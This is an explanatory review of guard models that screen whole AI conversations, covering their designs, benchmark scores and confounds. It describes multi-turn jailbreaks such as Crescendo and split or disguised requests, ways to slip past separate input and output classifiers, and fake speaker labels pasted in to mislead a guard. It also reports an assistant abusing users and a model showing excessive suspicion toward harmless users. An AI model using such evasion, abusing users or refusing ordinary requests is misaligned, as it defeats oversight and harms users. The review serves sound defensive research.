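Existing tools did poorly on the simpler task of separating safe replies from unsafe ones. Perspective scored an average F1 of 40.8 when it read only the reply, below the 50.8 from random guessing, because it labelled nearly everything safe. The better of two existing dialogue classifiers reached 66.5, compared with 85.7 for the new RoBERTa classifiers. Sun and colleagues suspect that the older dialogue classifiers had learned to ignore context because so many of their training examples were offensive without it. They instead check replies in two steps, first with a classifier that looks for openly harmful replies and then with one trained only on context-dependent harm.

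The findings of DiaSafety and the Wikipedia study are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured how much context helps on a random sample of Wikipedia comments, while Sun and colleagues measured how much it helps when the correct label depends on it. Suppose 5% of messages depend on context, and reading the context raises a classifier's accuracy on those from 50% to 85%. Accuracy rises by 35 points on a test made up entirely of such messages, but by only 1.75 points on a random sample, which could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

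Xenos and colleagues found this pattern within a single dataset. Adding the previous comment made no visible difference to Perspective's average error across all 10,000 comments, but it clearly reduced the error on those where context had changed the share of annotators who saw toxicity by at least 20 percentage points. The team also trained a model to find more such comments, so that future classifiers would have enough to learn from. Of the 250 comments it selected, 39.6% depended on context by the team's measure, compared with 17.2% of 250 random ones.

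None of these studies shows how common context-dependent harm is in conversations with an AI assistant. The comment studies sampled conversations between people, and Sun and colleagues chose their examples deliberately. DiaSafety contains only one message before each reply, so its scores do not show whether a classifier can spot a plan that emerges over several requests or a relationship that turns unhealthy over weeks.

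### Intent and content as separate labels

When a guard model reads a whole conversation, a verdict of "unsafe" could mean that the user wants something harmful or that the conversation contains something harmful. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026), a paper from Cisco AI Defense, uses two separate labels, each covering the full conversation. The intent label records whether anyone tried to cause or obtain harm, and the content label records whether harmful material appeared.

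A user can have harmful intent without the response being harmful, and a response can be harmful without the user intending it. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker has harmful intent even if the assistant refuses, while a summary of a forum thread can contain abuse of a real person even if the user who asked for it meant no harm. Berlin and Swanda argue that different customers need different labels. The operator of a public chatbot may only need to keep harmful content from reaching users, whereas a company may want to record harmful intent so that its security team can investigate repeated attempts.

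Consider a user who writes, "Help me make everyone at work think Dana is a thief. She isn't, but I want her gone." The assistant declines and offers to help him raise any real problem with his manager. He answers, "Fine. Just write a friendly note asking people to count the till after Dana's shifts," and the assistant writes it. The correct verdict depends on what the label describes:

| What the label describes | After the assistant declines | After the assistant writes the note |
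|---|---|---|
| The assistant's latest reply, read alone | Safe | Safe |
| The user's intent across the conversation | Harmful | Harmful |
| The content of the whole conversation | Safe | Harmful |

If a guard flags the conversation right after the refusal, the flag counts as correct in a test that labels intent but as a false alarm in one that labels content. The order in which two guards rank can therefore depend on which labels the test uses.

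The content label also doesn't record who wrote the harmful text. If the user had pasted in his own draft accusing Dana of theft, the conversation would contain harmful content even if the assistant had refused to work on it. Berlin and Swanda therefore treat harmful intent plus harmful content as a system failure only when the system produced or retrieved the material. To count how often the assistant wrongly complied, an operator also needs to know who wrote the text. WildGuard records this by labeling the request and the reply separately.

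People and models also need to agree on where each category ends. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 apply several definitions of non-violent crime, including four published ones, to the same 392 test conversations. The verdicts from any two definitions differed on 21% to 59% of the conversations, depending on the pair. They blame short definitions, which leave each reader to fill the gaps. They propose writing a detailed document for each category, which they call a constitution, with required elements, exceptions and worked examples. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long.

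They tested these documents on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. When GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 read a one-paragraph definition of harassment, they disagreed about intent in an estimated 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations. The estimate fell to 0.4 when they read the full constitution. Models also applied the documents more consistently than people did. On the intent label for non-violent crime, three human annotators disagreed on 30.1% of the test conversations, compared with 8.4% for three models from different companies.

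But models can agree and all be wrong. After several rounds of revision, the labels from the harassment constitution still missed 48% of the test conversations that human annotators had labeled harassment. Many of the remaining disagreements between models were about how readily each model inferred bad intent from the user's messages, which the written rules had not settled. In more than 15 cases the assistant had abused the user, which the rule about who could be a target of harassment did not cover. A definition written mainly with harmful users in mind can therefore miss abuse by the assistant.

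### When context makes harmless messages look harmful

Earlier messages can also mislead a guard. Human annotators often used context to recognise a joke, but a classifier may react to harmful words anywhere in its input. Perspective did roughly this on DiaSafety. When Sun and colleagues joined the previous message to the reply, Perspective's F1 score on unsafe replies rose from 11.5 to 57.7, but its score on safe replies fell from 70.2 to 58.8. They attribute the improvement to toxic language in the previous messages. If so, Perspective often flagged unsafe replies because of the message before them, and it would also flag a kind or sensible answer to a toxic message. Its developers trained it on single comments, so a guard trained on dialogue should do better.

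In one of Yu and colleagues' examples of counter-speech, "You're a sick person" looked hateful alone, but annotators who saw the crude insult it answered recognised it as an objection. More generally, profanity in the previous comment suggested that the reply was counter-speech rather than hate, while profanity in the reply suggested hate. A classifier that counts the previous speaker's language against the person replying will therefore tend to flag objections to abuse, as the single-message classifiers did on HateCheck.

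Liu and colleagues built pairs of dialogues to test whether a model can tell when context should change the verdict. Each dialogue has three user turns about a photograph. In the context-switch pairs, the opening messages differ but the follow-up questions are nearly the same. For example, asking which rocks on a cliff might give way is sensible for a hiker who has asked about safety, but alarming from someone who has asked where to push another person off. In the escalation pairs, the first two turns match and the last one reveals whether the user means harm.

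The 15 models tested were assistants, not separate guards, and each was asked to pick the user's true intent from four options. Two of them showed opposite weaknesses. In the escalation dialogues, Qwen3-VL-8B identified the intent in 93% of harmless cases but only 49% of harmful ones. In the context-switch dialogues, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it in 96% of harmful cases but only 73% of harmless ones. Some of Claude's errors may have been wrong guesses about a harmless purpose, since two of the four options were distractors. But its answers in the harmless dialogues also scored only 2.75 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.15 for GPT 5.2, which is consistent with too much suspicion.

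Instructions to be more careful did not fix this. When Liu and colleagues added a defensive prompt to Qwen3-VL-8B, the model became more cautious but no better at recognising why caution was necessary. On context switches, its score for responding safely to harmful dialogues rose from 2.87 to 4.05 out of 5, but the share of those dialogues in which it identified the harmful intent fell from 76% to 54%.

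A guard that judges the whole conversation can also keep blocking after the harmful requests have stopped, which is why Anthropic's guards may trigger again after a user switches back to the stronger model. If the user who wanted Dana gone later asks for help with a cake recipe, a guard that blocks on the intent label will refuse him. To avoid this, the guard must check whether the latest request still serves the earlier purpose, but a user can easily disguise a request that does, as the note about counting the till shows.

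## How a guard model reads a whole dialogue

A language model takes in a single text, so before a guard can judge a dialogue, software has to join the messages and label each with its author. Designs differ in how much of the dialogue they include, whose messages the guard judges, and whether it judges them before, during or after the assistant's reply.

In turn 1 of an invented dialogue, a user writes, "Mum is getting forgetful. Can I manage her bank account for her?" In turn 2, the assistant tells him to ask her bank to authorise him. In turn 3, he writes, "Done. How do I take some out without her noticing?" In turn 4, the assistant answers, "Switch her statements to paperless and have the alerts sent to your phone." Turn 4 alone is ordinary advice about a bank account, and it is unclear from turn 3 alone what he wants to take. Read after turn 1, they describe a theft from a vulnerable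 person.

### Generative guards

A generative guard receives instructions and a transcript, and writes its verdict as text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template for Llama Guard 3, which has four parts:

1. a task line that names the role to judge, either "User" or "Agent" (Meta's word for the assistant)
2. the list of harm categories
3. the conversation, with "User:" or "Agent:" before each message
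4. a closing instruction to assess only the last message from the named role, writing "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second

Because the categories are part of the text, an operator can change the policy by rewriting the list, without retraining the model.

To check turn 3, the operator's software enters the role "User" and a transcript of turns 1 to 3. If the guard detects the theft, it outputs "unsafe" and then "S2", the code for non-violent crimes.

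The guard writes these words in the same way as any language model writes text, by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Where the verdict belongs, nearly all the probability should fall on "safe" and "unsafe", so an operator with access to the probabilities can use them as a score. If the model's raw values for the two words are z<sub>safe</sub> and z<sub>unsafe</sub>, and the operator ignores all other words, then

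score = e<sup>z<sub>unsafe</sub></sup> / (e<sup>z<sub>safe</sub></sup> + e<sup>z<sub>unsafe</sub></sup>) = σ(z<sub>unsafe</sub> − z<sub>safe</sub>)

where σ is the function that single-message classifiers use. Raw values of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe" give a score of σ(1.5), or 0.82, which the operator can compare with a threshold.

Some installations return only the model's text output. Mozilla.ai's software for running Llama Guard 3 reports the verdict and category codes but no score, so users have no threshold to adjust. Cloudflare's *llama guard 3 8b* lists a default temperature of 0.6, which makes the model choose its words partly at random. At that temperature, a message with a 40% probability of "unsafe" would get that verdict about a third of the time, so it could pass on one run and fail on the next.

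The template has the guard assess only one speaker's last message, so the operator has to run it twice to cover a request and its reply. Meta also instructs operators to leave out the agent's response when the guard assesses the user's input. In the example, the operator runs the guard after turn 3 to check the request, then again after turn 4, with "Agent" as the role and all four turns in the transcript, to check the reply. The first check can stop the request from reaching the assistant, but the second can stop the reply only if the application has held it back until it is complete.

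With the original Llama Guard template, the model judged the named role's messages across the conversation, not just the last one, so the request in turn 3 could still make the user's side "unsafe" after he had changed the subject. The later wording has the model give each new message its own verdict and use older messages as context.

Other guards judge both speakers in one call. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* returns one rating for the user's message and another for the agent's response, if there is one. *LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard that reads whole conversations containing text and images. For each side, it writes a rating, a list of violated policies and an explanation.

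To reduce false alarms on good replies to harmful requests, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite unsafe replies into acceptable ones, then labelled the assistant's side of those dialogues safe. They also removed one speaker's messages from some training examples so that the guard would learn to judge incomplete dialogues. A single call takes less computation than two, but it can't cover the reply until the assistant has written it, so an operator who wants to stop turn 3 from reaching the assistant still needs an earlier call.

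### Streaming guards

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a guard from the team behind the Qwen language models. Qwen3Guard-Gen is a generative guard with separate templates for the last user message and the last assistant message. When it judges a reply, it also reports whether the assistant refused. Qwen3Guard-Stream is a streaming guard, which gives verdicts while the assistant is still writing. It scores every token of the reply as it arrives instead of generating text.

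The streaming version is a Qwen3 language model with two heads on its final layer. One judges the user's prompt and the other the assistant's response. At each token the model produces a vector *h* that depends on all the text up to that point. The response head turns *h* into probabilities in two steps:

x = LayerNorm(W<sub>1</sub>h)

(p<sub>safe</sub>, p<sub>controversial</sub>, p<sub>unsafe</sub>) = softmax(W<sub>2</sub>x)

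The weights W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> come from training. LayerNorm rescales the vector, and softmax converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. A similar calculation gives the harm category. The prompt head has the same form but separate weights, so the guard can learn different standards for requests and replies.

In training, the prompt head gave a verdict only at the end of the user's message, whereas the response head gave one at every token. A 200-token reply therefore gets 200 verdicts, and one false alarm could cut off a harmless answer. To reduce this risk, Zhao and colleagues flag a reply only when two tokens in a row are judged unsafe or controversial. If the verdicts are safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe, unsafe, the reply is flagged at the fifth token.

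In the example, the software sends turn 3 to the guard and the assistant at the same time. The prompt head can stop the conversation there. If it doesn't, the response head classifies turn 4 token by token and may stop the assistant after "Switch her statements to paperless", when the user has already read half of the advice. The technical report does not specify how the operator should supply earlier turns. If the guard's text starts at turn 1, every vector *h* can reflect the mother's forgetfulness, but if it starts at turn 3, the guard lacks that information.

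A generative guard can imitate streaming by rereading the reply as it grows, but the computation this takes rises quickly. Zhao and colleagues simulated it by resubmitting the whole reply after every 32 new tokens. For a 320-token reply, the generative guard would read 1,760 tokens of reply text in total, while the streaming guard would read each of the 320 once.

The streaming version is slightly less accurate because it has to judge unfinished text. The largest streaming model had an average F1 score of 81.1 across seven English test sets of replies, compared with 83.9 for the generative model of the same size. To measure how soon the streaming version reacts, annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 replies. The first token it flagged was in the marked sentence in almost 86% of cases. It was slower on 569 outputs that also contained the assistant's written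 reasoning, detecting the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

An operator can hold back a little text so that the user doesn't see the start of a harmful response. Zhao and colleagues tested the guard in CARE, a system that discards text when the guard flags it and has the assistant try again, with a buffer of 40 tokens and up to five retries. For a small Qwen3 assistant that wasn't using written reasoning, the share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 85.7% according to a larger Qwen model, and from 64.7% to 95.7% according to WildGuard. The retries made users wait for an average of 70 extra tokens.

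The label "controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on which policy applies. Turn 3 without turn 1 could plausibly get this label, since the user could be taking biscuits from a tin. In strict mode, the operator treats controversial content as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. On requests from Aegis, a test set with a strict policy, the largest generative model had an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

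The third label therefore lets one model serve operators with different policies, but it also inflates the published averages. Zhao and colleagues report an average F1 of 90.0 for this model on seven sets of English requests, but they chose the better mode for each set. An operator could get that figure only by knowing in advance which mode suits the traffic. With either mode fixed throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, the best competing guard in their comparison.

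### Exchange classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first published system of this kind, which used one classifier for input and another for output. It was meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attack methods that get detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field such as chemical weapons. The input classifier was a language model that read the entire input inside a template and classified it by next-token prediction. The output classifier read only the assistant's output and produced a score at every token.

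Each score from the output classifier estimated whether the complete output would be harmful, given the text so far. Training it on that question raises a difficulty, because stopping a reply is irreversible. If the classifier is confident of harm at token 50 and changes its mind at token 60, the user has already lost the rest of the answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it partly on its highest score so far:

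p<sub>t</sub> = (1 − ω) · σ(z<sub>t</sub>) + ω · max<sub>τ≤t</sub> σ(z<sub>τ</sub>)

Here z<sub>t</sub> is the raw score at token *t*. The weight ω started at 0, so that every token contributed to early training, and rose to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. After that, one confident mistake early in a harmless output was penalized at every later token.

Anthropic paid people to look for universal jailbreaks in an early prototype. It withstood more than an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks, but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. One attack seemed to succeed completely until the team found that a software error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier raised a flag. A later version blocked over 95% of attacks in automated tests, compared with 14% for the assistant alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of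 computation by 23.7%.

This pair was weak because neither classifier read the request and the reply together. An attacker could get past the input classifier by spreading a harmful request across innocent-looking material, and have the assistant word its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request. Turn 4 of the bank example also looks harmless on its own, though nobody deliberately disguised it. Such attacks usually made the assistant less capable. In two trials, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% in one and 49% in the other. But Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find versions that reduced the assistant's abilities less.

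Their 2026 solution was an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt, then checks the reply so far after each batch of tokens, together with the input that led to it. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. The table shows what each design receives in the bank example.

| Design | When turn 3 arrives | While the assistant writes turn 4 | When it can intervene |
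|---|---|---|---|
| Generative guard, two calls | Policy and turns 1–3 | Nothing until the reply is complete, then policy and turns 1–4 | Before the reply starts, or after it ends |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Turn 3 and any earlier turns the operator supplies | The same text, plus each new token of turn 4 | Before the reply starts, or from its second token |
| Anthropic's 2025 pair | Input classifier: instructions and turns 1–3 | Output classifier: turn 4 so far, without turns 1–3 | Before the reply starts, or at any token |
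| Exchange classifier | Turns 1–3 | Turns 1–3 and turn 4 so far | Before the reply starts, or after any batch of tokens |

Cunningham and colleagues compared the old and new designs by again paying people to attack both. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They then developed and tested two versions of the exchange classifier that needed less compute.

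| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Attacks per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

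The difference in the first comparison could easily be luck. At the old system's rate, the attackers would have found about four high-risk attacks in 226,000 attempts, and they found two. The combined result for the three exchange-based systems is more convincing, with eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. The classifiers also protected different Claude models between tests, and for the last two systems the team replaced half of the target questions and gave attackers sample questions with the marking criteria. The samples and criteria should have made attacks easier to find, so they don't explain the improvement.

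The refusal rates include correct refusals, so they are not exactly false-positive rates. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but the two systems also had different thresholds and policies. Their own version of the old pair already had a rate of 0.073%, so the exchange design accounts for only part of the drop.

Using a larger model to read the exchange increased compute by half, so the team moved to two-stage screening. A small exchange classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a model that needed roughly three times as much compute. If running the larger model on all traffic would take 100 units of compute, the first stage takes about 33 and the second about 10, so the first stage accounts for most of the total.

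The final system replaced that first stage with a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the assistant's internal vectors. The assistant already computes these vectors as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters.

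The probe also had to learn when harm begins, even though each training exchange had only one label for the whole text. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless sentence and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared sentence towards 50%. The team instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could score the opening as harmless without penalty. The team also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not cause a flag.

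On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe alone did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes often enough that combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the combined raw score was

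z<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 · z<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 · z<sub>classifier</sub>

The second stage can therefore overrule the probe. If the probe gives a raw score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, which corresponds to a 44% probability of harm. But the second stage can correct only false alarms, because the larger classifier never reads a harmful exchange that the probe fails to flag.

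### Warning the assistant before it replies

A moderator can also read the conversation after the user's latest message and warn the assistant before it answers. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a moderator, called STREAM, which is unrelated to Qwen3Guard-Stream. If STREAM detects harmful intent across several turns, it adds a warning to the user's message, and the assistant decides what to do. In the bank example, it would read turns 1 to 3 and might warn that the user seems to want his mother's money without her consent.

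The moderator is a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. For its training data, annotators who knew the attacker's goal labelled each turn of 2,177 dialogues with any harmful intent, its category and its severity from 0 to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote explanations for the labels, and the moderator learned to produce both the reasoning and the warning.

Kuo and colleagues tested it against three automated attack methods that work towards a harmful answer over several turns. An attack counted as successful only if a judging model gave the result its most severe score. The table shows the percentage of attacks on GPT-4.1 that succeeded.

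| Protection | Crescendo | ActorAttack | X-Teaming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 62 | 100 | 83.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76 | 58 | 98 | 77.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 64 | 36 | 98 | 66.0 |
| STREAM's base model, without the training | 82 | 58 | 98 | 79.3 |
| STREAM | 18 | 14 | 90 | 40.7 |

The training clearly helped, since the same base model did little without it. But the result against ActorAttack is partly a test on familiar material, because the training dialogues included attacks of that type. STREAM had little effect on X-Teaming. The comparison with the other guards also depends on how the assistant responded to their warnings. When Llama Guard flagged a dialogue, for example, the assistant received only the name of a harm category, whereas STREAM supplied a specific warning. The established guards may therefore have recognised some attacks that the assistant still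 complied with.

When this moderator raises a false alarm, the user still gets an answer, though it may be a worse one. GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 91.3% to 87.2% with STREAM in place, while the other guards lowered it by at most 0.9 points. Whether the moderator misses an attack or correctly warns of one, the outcome depends entirely on the assistant's judgement. An operator who must be certain that a flagged request goes unanswered still has to block it.

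### How much history the guard receives

Every design so far can work on a shortened conversation, and early ones often did. Sun, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *CONSCENDI*, trained guards for assistants that help people find restaurants, buses and flights. The guard received the last two user messages and the two replies to them, and named the rule the assistant had broken, if any. One rule barred the restaurant assistant from mentioning discounts. The team reasoned that the latest reply alone could lack important context, while a longer history would make the guard slower.

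GPT-4 wrote the training conversations. For each conversation that broke a rule, it also wrote a version that changed only the last reply so that it broke no rule, so the guard had to learn what made the reply wrong. On types of violation absent from training, the best fine-tuned guard named the correct outcome in 93% to 96% of cases, depending on the domain. GPT-4, given a prompt and five examples, did so in 58% to 85%. Sun, Nair and colleagues deliberately chose rules that a reader could check within a couple of exchanges, so these results don't show that four messages are enough in general.

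A window of four messages just covers the bank example. If the user then asks, "What if the bank rings her?" and the assistant answers, the window moves to turns 3 to 6. The guard no longer sees the message about the mother's forgetfulness or the one about authorising her son. The remaining text still looks suspicious, but it could describe a couple planning a surprise. This design always removes the oldest text first, and users often state their purpose or describe the other person near the start. Like single-message screening, truncation also hides the assistant's older mistakes from the guard.

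Modern guards can hold far more text. Cloudflare gives its hosted Llama Guard 3 a limit of 131,072 tokens, enough for most conversations, and charges $0.484 per million input tokens. Cost is now a stronger reason to truncate than capacity. If a conversation has 100 messages of 100 tokens each and the guard reads the entire history at every message, it processes 505,000 tokens, which costs about 24 cents before adding the policy text. A window of four messages reduces this to 39,400 tokens and about 2 cents. An operator can also carry forward a running risk score instead of the old messages.

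The surrounding software may shorten the conversation even when the model could read all of it. Mozilla.ai's tool accepts one user prompt and, optionally, one reply, but not a list of earlier messages. Through this tool, Llama Guard 3 would receive turns 3 and 4 of the bank example but not turn 1. Cunningham and colleagues also limited exchanges to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with separate classifiers on recorded attacks, so their comparison doesn't show how either performs on much longer exchanges.

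The guard's input must also show who wrote each message. Many services accept a list in which every message has a role, and their software converts the list into the guard's template. In an example from Ollama's *llama guard3*, the list ends with an assistant message, so the verdict is about that message. Cloudflare requires the roles to alternate between user and assistant, so the assistant's earlier replies precede each later user message. Text from a search result or a file therefore has no role of its own, and the operator has to place it under one of the two speakers. The guard may then treat it as that speaker's words.

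Labels such as "User:" and "Agent:" are ordinary text, so they can appear inside a message. The son might paste an old chat log, with its speaker labels, into his next question. Unless the software changes those labels first, the guard may mistake the pasted lines for real turns and judge something the assistant never wrote.

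## How well dialogue guards detect harm, and what their scores measure

The same guard can score almost perfectly on one set of dialogues and only a little better than chance on another. Some dialogues are harder to judge, but the harmful and harmless examples in a test may also differ in incidental ways, such as length. Studies that run several guards on the same dialogues help separate these causes.

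### A running risk score

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, compared several guards with a system of their own. They study what they call conversational risk accumulation, in which a conversation breaks a safety policy although every exchange looks low-risk when read separately. Their system tracks three signals:

- drift, which is how far the conversation has moved from the user's opening request
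- accumulation, which is how much sensitive information the assistant has disclosed about particular people, organisations or places
- the compliance trend, which rises when the assistant's refusals become less frequent

To measure drift, the software turns the opening request and a summary of the current conversation into vectors and calculates one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For accumulation, each disclosed detail has a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information, and the total rises faster as the profile of a person nears completion. The compliance trend comes from the slope of a line fitted to the assistant's refusals over the last six turns. The simplest version of the system scales all three signals and adds them with fixed weights:

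risk<sub>t</sub> = 0.35 · drift<sub>t</sub> + 0.45 · accumulation<sub>t</sub> + 0.20 · compliance<sub>t</sub>

Suppose the signals are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 after turn 4, which gives a risk of 0.325. After turn 5 they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the risk is 0.47. That exceeds the suggested warning level of 0.45, even if nothing in turn 5 looks harmful on its own.

The fixed weights worked badly, so the team also trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, to combine the signals. At each turn it receives a list of eight numbers, x<sub>t</sub>. These are the three signals, the length of the reply, the turn's position, the number of newly mentioned entities, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and the score from any single-message filter already in use. The network then updates its memory, h<sub>t</sub>, and calculates a risk score:

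h<sub>t</sub> = GRU(h<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

p<sub>t</sub> = σ(w · h<sub>t</sub> + b)

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a network layer that learns how much of its memory to keep at each step. This lets CRA-Net take turns 1 to 4 into account at turn 5 without reprocessing them. The conversation's score is the highest p<sub>t</sub> so far.

The team trained CRA-Net on synthetic conversations with eight user turns each, built from templates for five kinds of attack, such as splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions or hiding it between long harmless messages. Each attack has a harmless counterpart of the same length on a similar topic. Every turn of an attack is labeled harmful, including its harmless opening, but later turns count for more in training, and the last turn has eight times the weight of the first.

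A first version of CRA-Net, which covered three kinds of attack, had an AUROC of 0.993 on unseen synthetic conversations. When the team paraphrased the templates with GPT-4o-mini, then retrained and retested the network, its AUROC was 0.829, so the original score had depended partly on repeated wording. CRA-Net also generalised poorly to new kinds of attack. When it was trained on four kinds and tested on the fifth, its AUROC averaged 0.628. When split-up requests were the kind left out of training, its AUROC was 0.339, which is worse than guessing.

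### Results on human-written attacks

The team then tested CRA-Net, without further training, on 750 attacks that it describes as human-written and 222 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot transcripts. All 972 conversations have three user turns. The two established guards read the full transcripts. The last column shows the share of harmless conversations that each screen would flag at a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the attacks.

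| Screen | AUROC | False alarms at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight sum of the three signals | 0.063 | 98.7% |
| Drift alone | 0.616 | 64.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.695 | 100% |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 | 16.2% |
| CRA-Net, trained to ignore the kind of attack | 0.929 | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.997 | 100% |

The fixed-weight sum gave nearly every harmless conversation a higher score than nearly every attack. Mishra and colleagues saw the same reversal in an earlier comparison and attributed it to the drift signal, which responds to any change of topic. An ordinary user may ask about a recipe and then a train, while an attacker stays on one subject.

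Qwen3Guard had the best AUROC, but its two results contradict each other. A guard that has to flag every harmless conversation to catch 90% of attacks can have an AUROC of at most 0.95, so at least one of Qwen3Guard's figures must be wrong, or the team did not set the threshold as described. Llama Guard's two results are compatible, since a guard that gives many attacks its lowest possible score has to flag everything to catch 90% of them.

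CRA-Net would also have provided less protection than its AUROC of 0.919 suggests. At a threshold the team had chosen in advance using synthetic conversations, it flagged 1.8% of the harmless conversations but caught only 20.7% of the attacks. If 1% of conversations were harmful, only about one flag in ten would be correct. An operator could lower the threshold, but would need realistic labelled attacks to know how far.

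The table has no keyword filter and no classifier that judges the harm in each message separately. Drift is the closest substitute, but it measures changes of subject, not harm. The results therefore show that some screens rank these conversations much better than others, but they don't show how many of the attacks a good single-message classifier would have caught.

On the synthetic conversations, Llama Guard had an AUROC of 0.996 and Qwen3Guard 0.992, although neither was trained on them. Llama Guard's fall to 0.695 shows that a high score on template-based attacks may be a poor guide to performance on other attacks. Mishra and colleagues recommend CRA-Net mainly where an operator needs a fast score at every turn. In their timings, the network took 0.2 milliseconds to process a conversation. Calculating its input signals took another 73 milliseconds for each new turn, while Llama Guard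 took 84 milliseconds to read a full transcript, so including the signals removes most of CRA-Net's speed advantage.

### When counting turns is enough

A classifier can score well without using anything the user or assistant wrote. Suppose a test set contains eight dialogues, and the classifier's risk score for each is the number of user turns.

| Correct label | User turns in each dialogue |
|---|---|
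| Unsafe | 8, 7, 6, 4 |
| Safe | 5, 3, 2, 1 |

The unsafe dialogue is longer in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of one unsafe and one safe dialogue, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. Flagging every dialogue with at least four turns catches all the unsafe ones and raises one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.89. In deployment, this classifier would flag a user who planned a holiday over 20 messages and pass a single message asking how to make a nerve agent. If all eight dialogues had the same number of turns, their scores would tie and the AUROC would be 0.5.

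The attacks in the human-written test come from CoSafe, a public dataset in which later messages use words such as "it" to refer back to something harmful. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme version of this problem in a collection of 1,800 CoSafe conversations. The 750 gradual attacks all have three user turns and the other 1,050 conversations all have one, so turn count alone separates the two classes perfectly (AUROC 1.0). The other class isn't safe either, since it includes many attacks that ask for something harmful directly.

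The fixed-weight sum had an AUROC of 0.9999 on this collection, while GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge the transcripts, scored only 0.659. A model that detects harm should do badly here, because it should also flag the one-message attacks. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the one-turn conversations with 132 harmless three-turn ones, the AUROC of the fixed-weight sum fell to 0.083. In another check, a threshold chosen on CoSafe flagged all 120 ordinary conversations in the sample. They therefore warn against treating CoSafe scores as evidence that a guard works, and in their main tests they gave both classes the same number of user turns.

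Length can also work in the opposite direction. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to predict whether an attack would succeed from how the conversation moved between topics. They generated 7,525 attacks on four assistants with Crescendo, an automated method that starts with mild questions and becomes more specific. Each attack ended when it succeeded or after eight turns, so every failed attack lasted eight turns, while successful ones took 3.3 on average.

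Their system represents each message as a point in a space where similar messages are close together, and the conversation as a path through those points. It measures properties such as the path's length, how directly it moves, and whether it returns to earlier topics. Simple classifiers trained on these measurements had an AUROC of 0.991. Removing the number of turns from the inputs made almost no difference, because conversations with more turns usually have longer paths, so the classifiers could still use conversation length indirectly.

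To remove this cue, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations that reached six turns and cut them off at that point. This left 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9% were successful attacks. The AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on how they represented the messages and which classifier they used. When the classifiers predicted that an attack would succeed, they were right only about three times in ten.

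They also estimated how much of the original result came from length. The calculation assumes that length and the path's other properties are independent and normally distributed within each class:

AUROC = Φ(√(d<sub>length</sub>² + d<sub>shape</sub>²) / √2)

Each *d* is the distance between the averages of the two classes, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a combined distance of 3.35. The best score after cutting, 0.700, corresponds to a distance of 0.74 for shape alone. Since 0.74² is 4.9% of 3.35², length accounts for the other 95.1%. This estimate is rough because the two AUROCs come from different sets of conversations, but it agrees with the large drop in the direct test.

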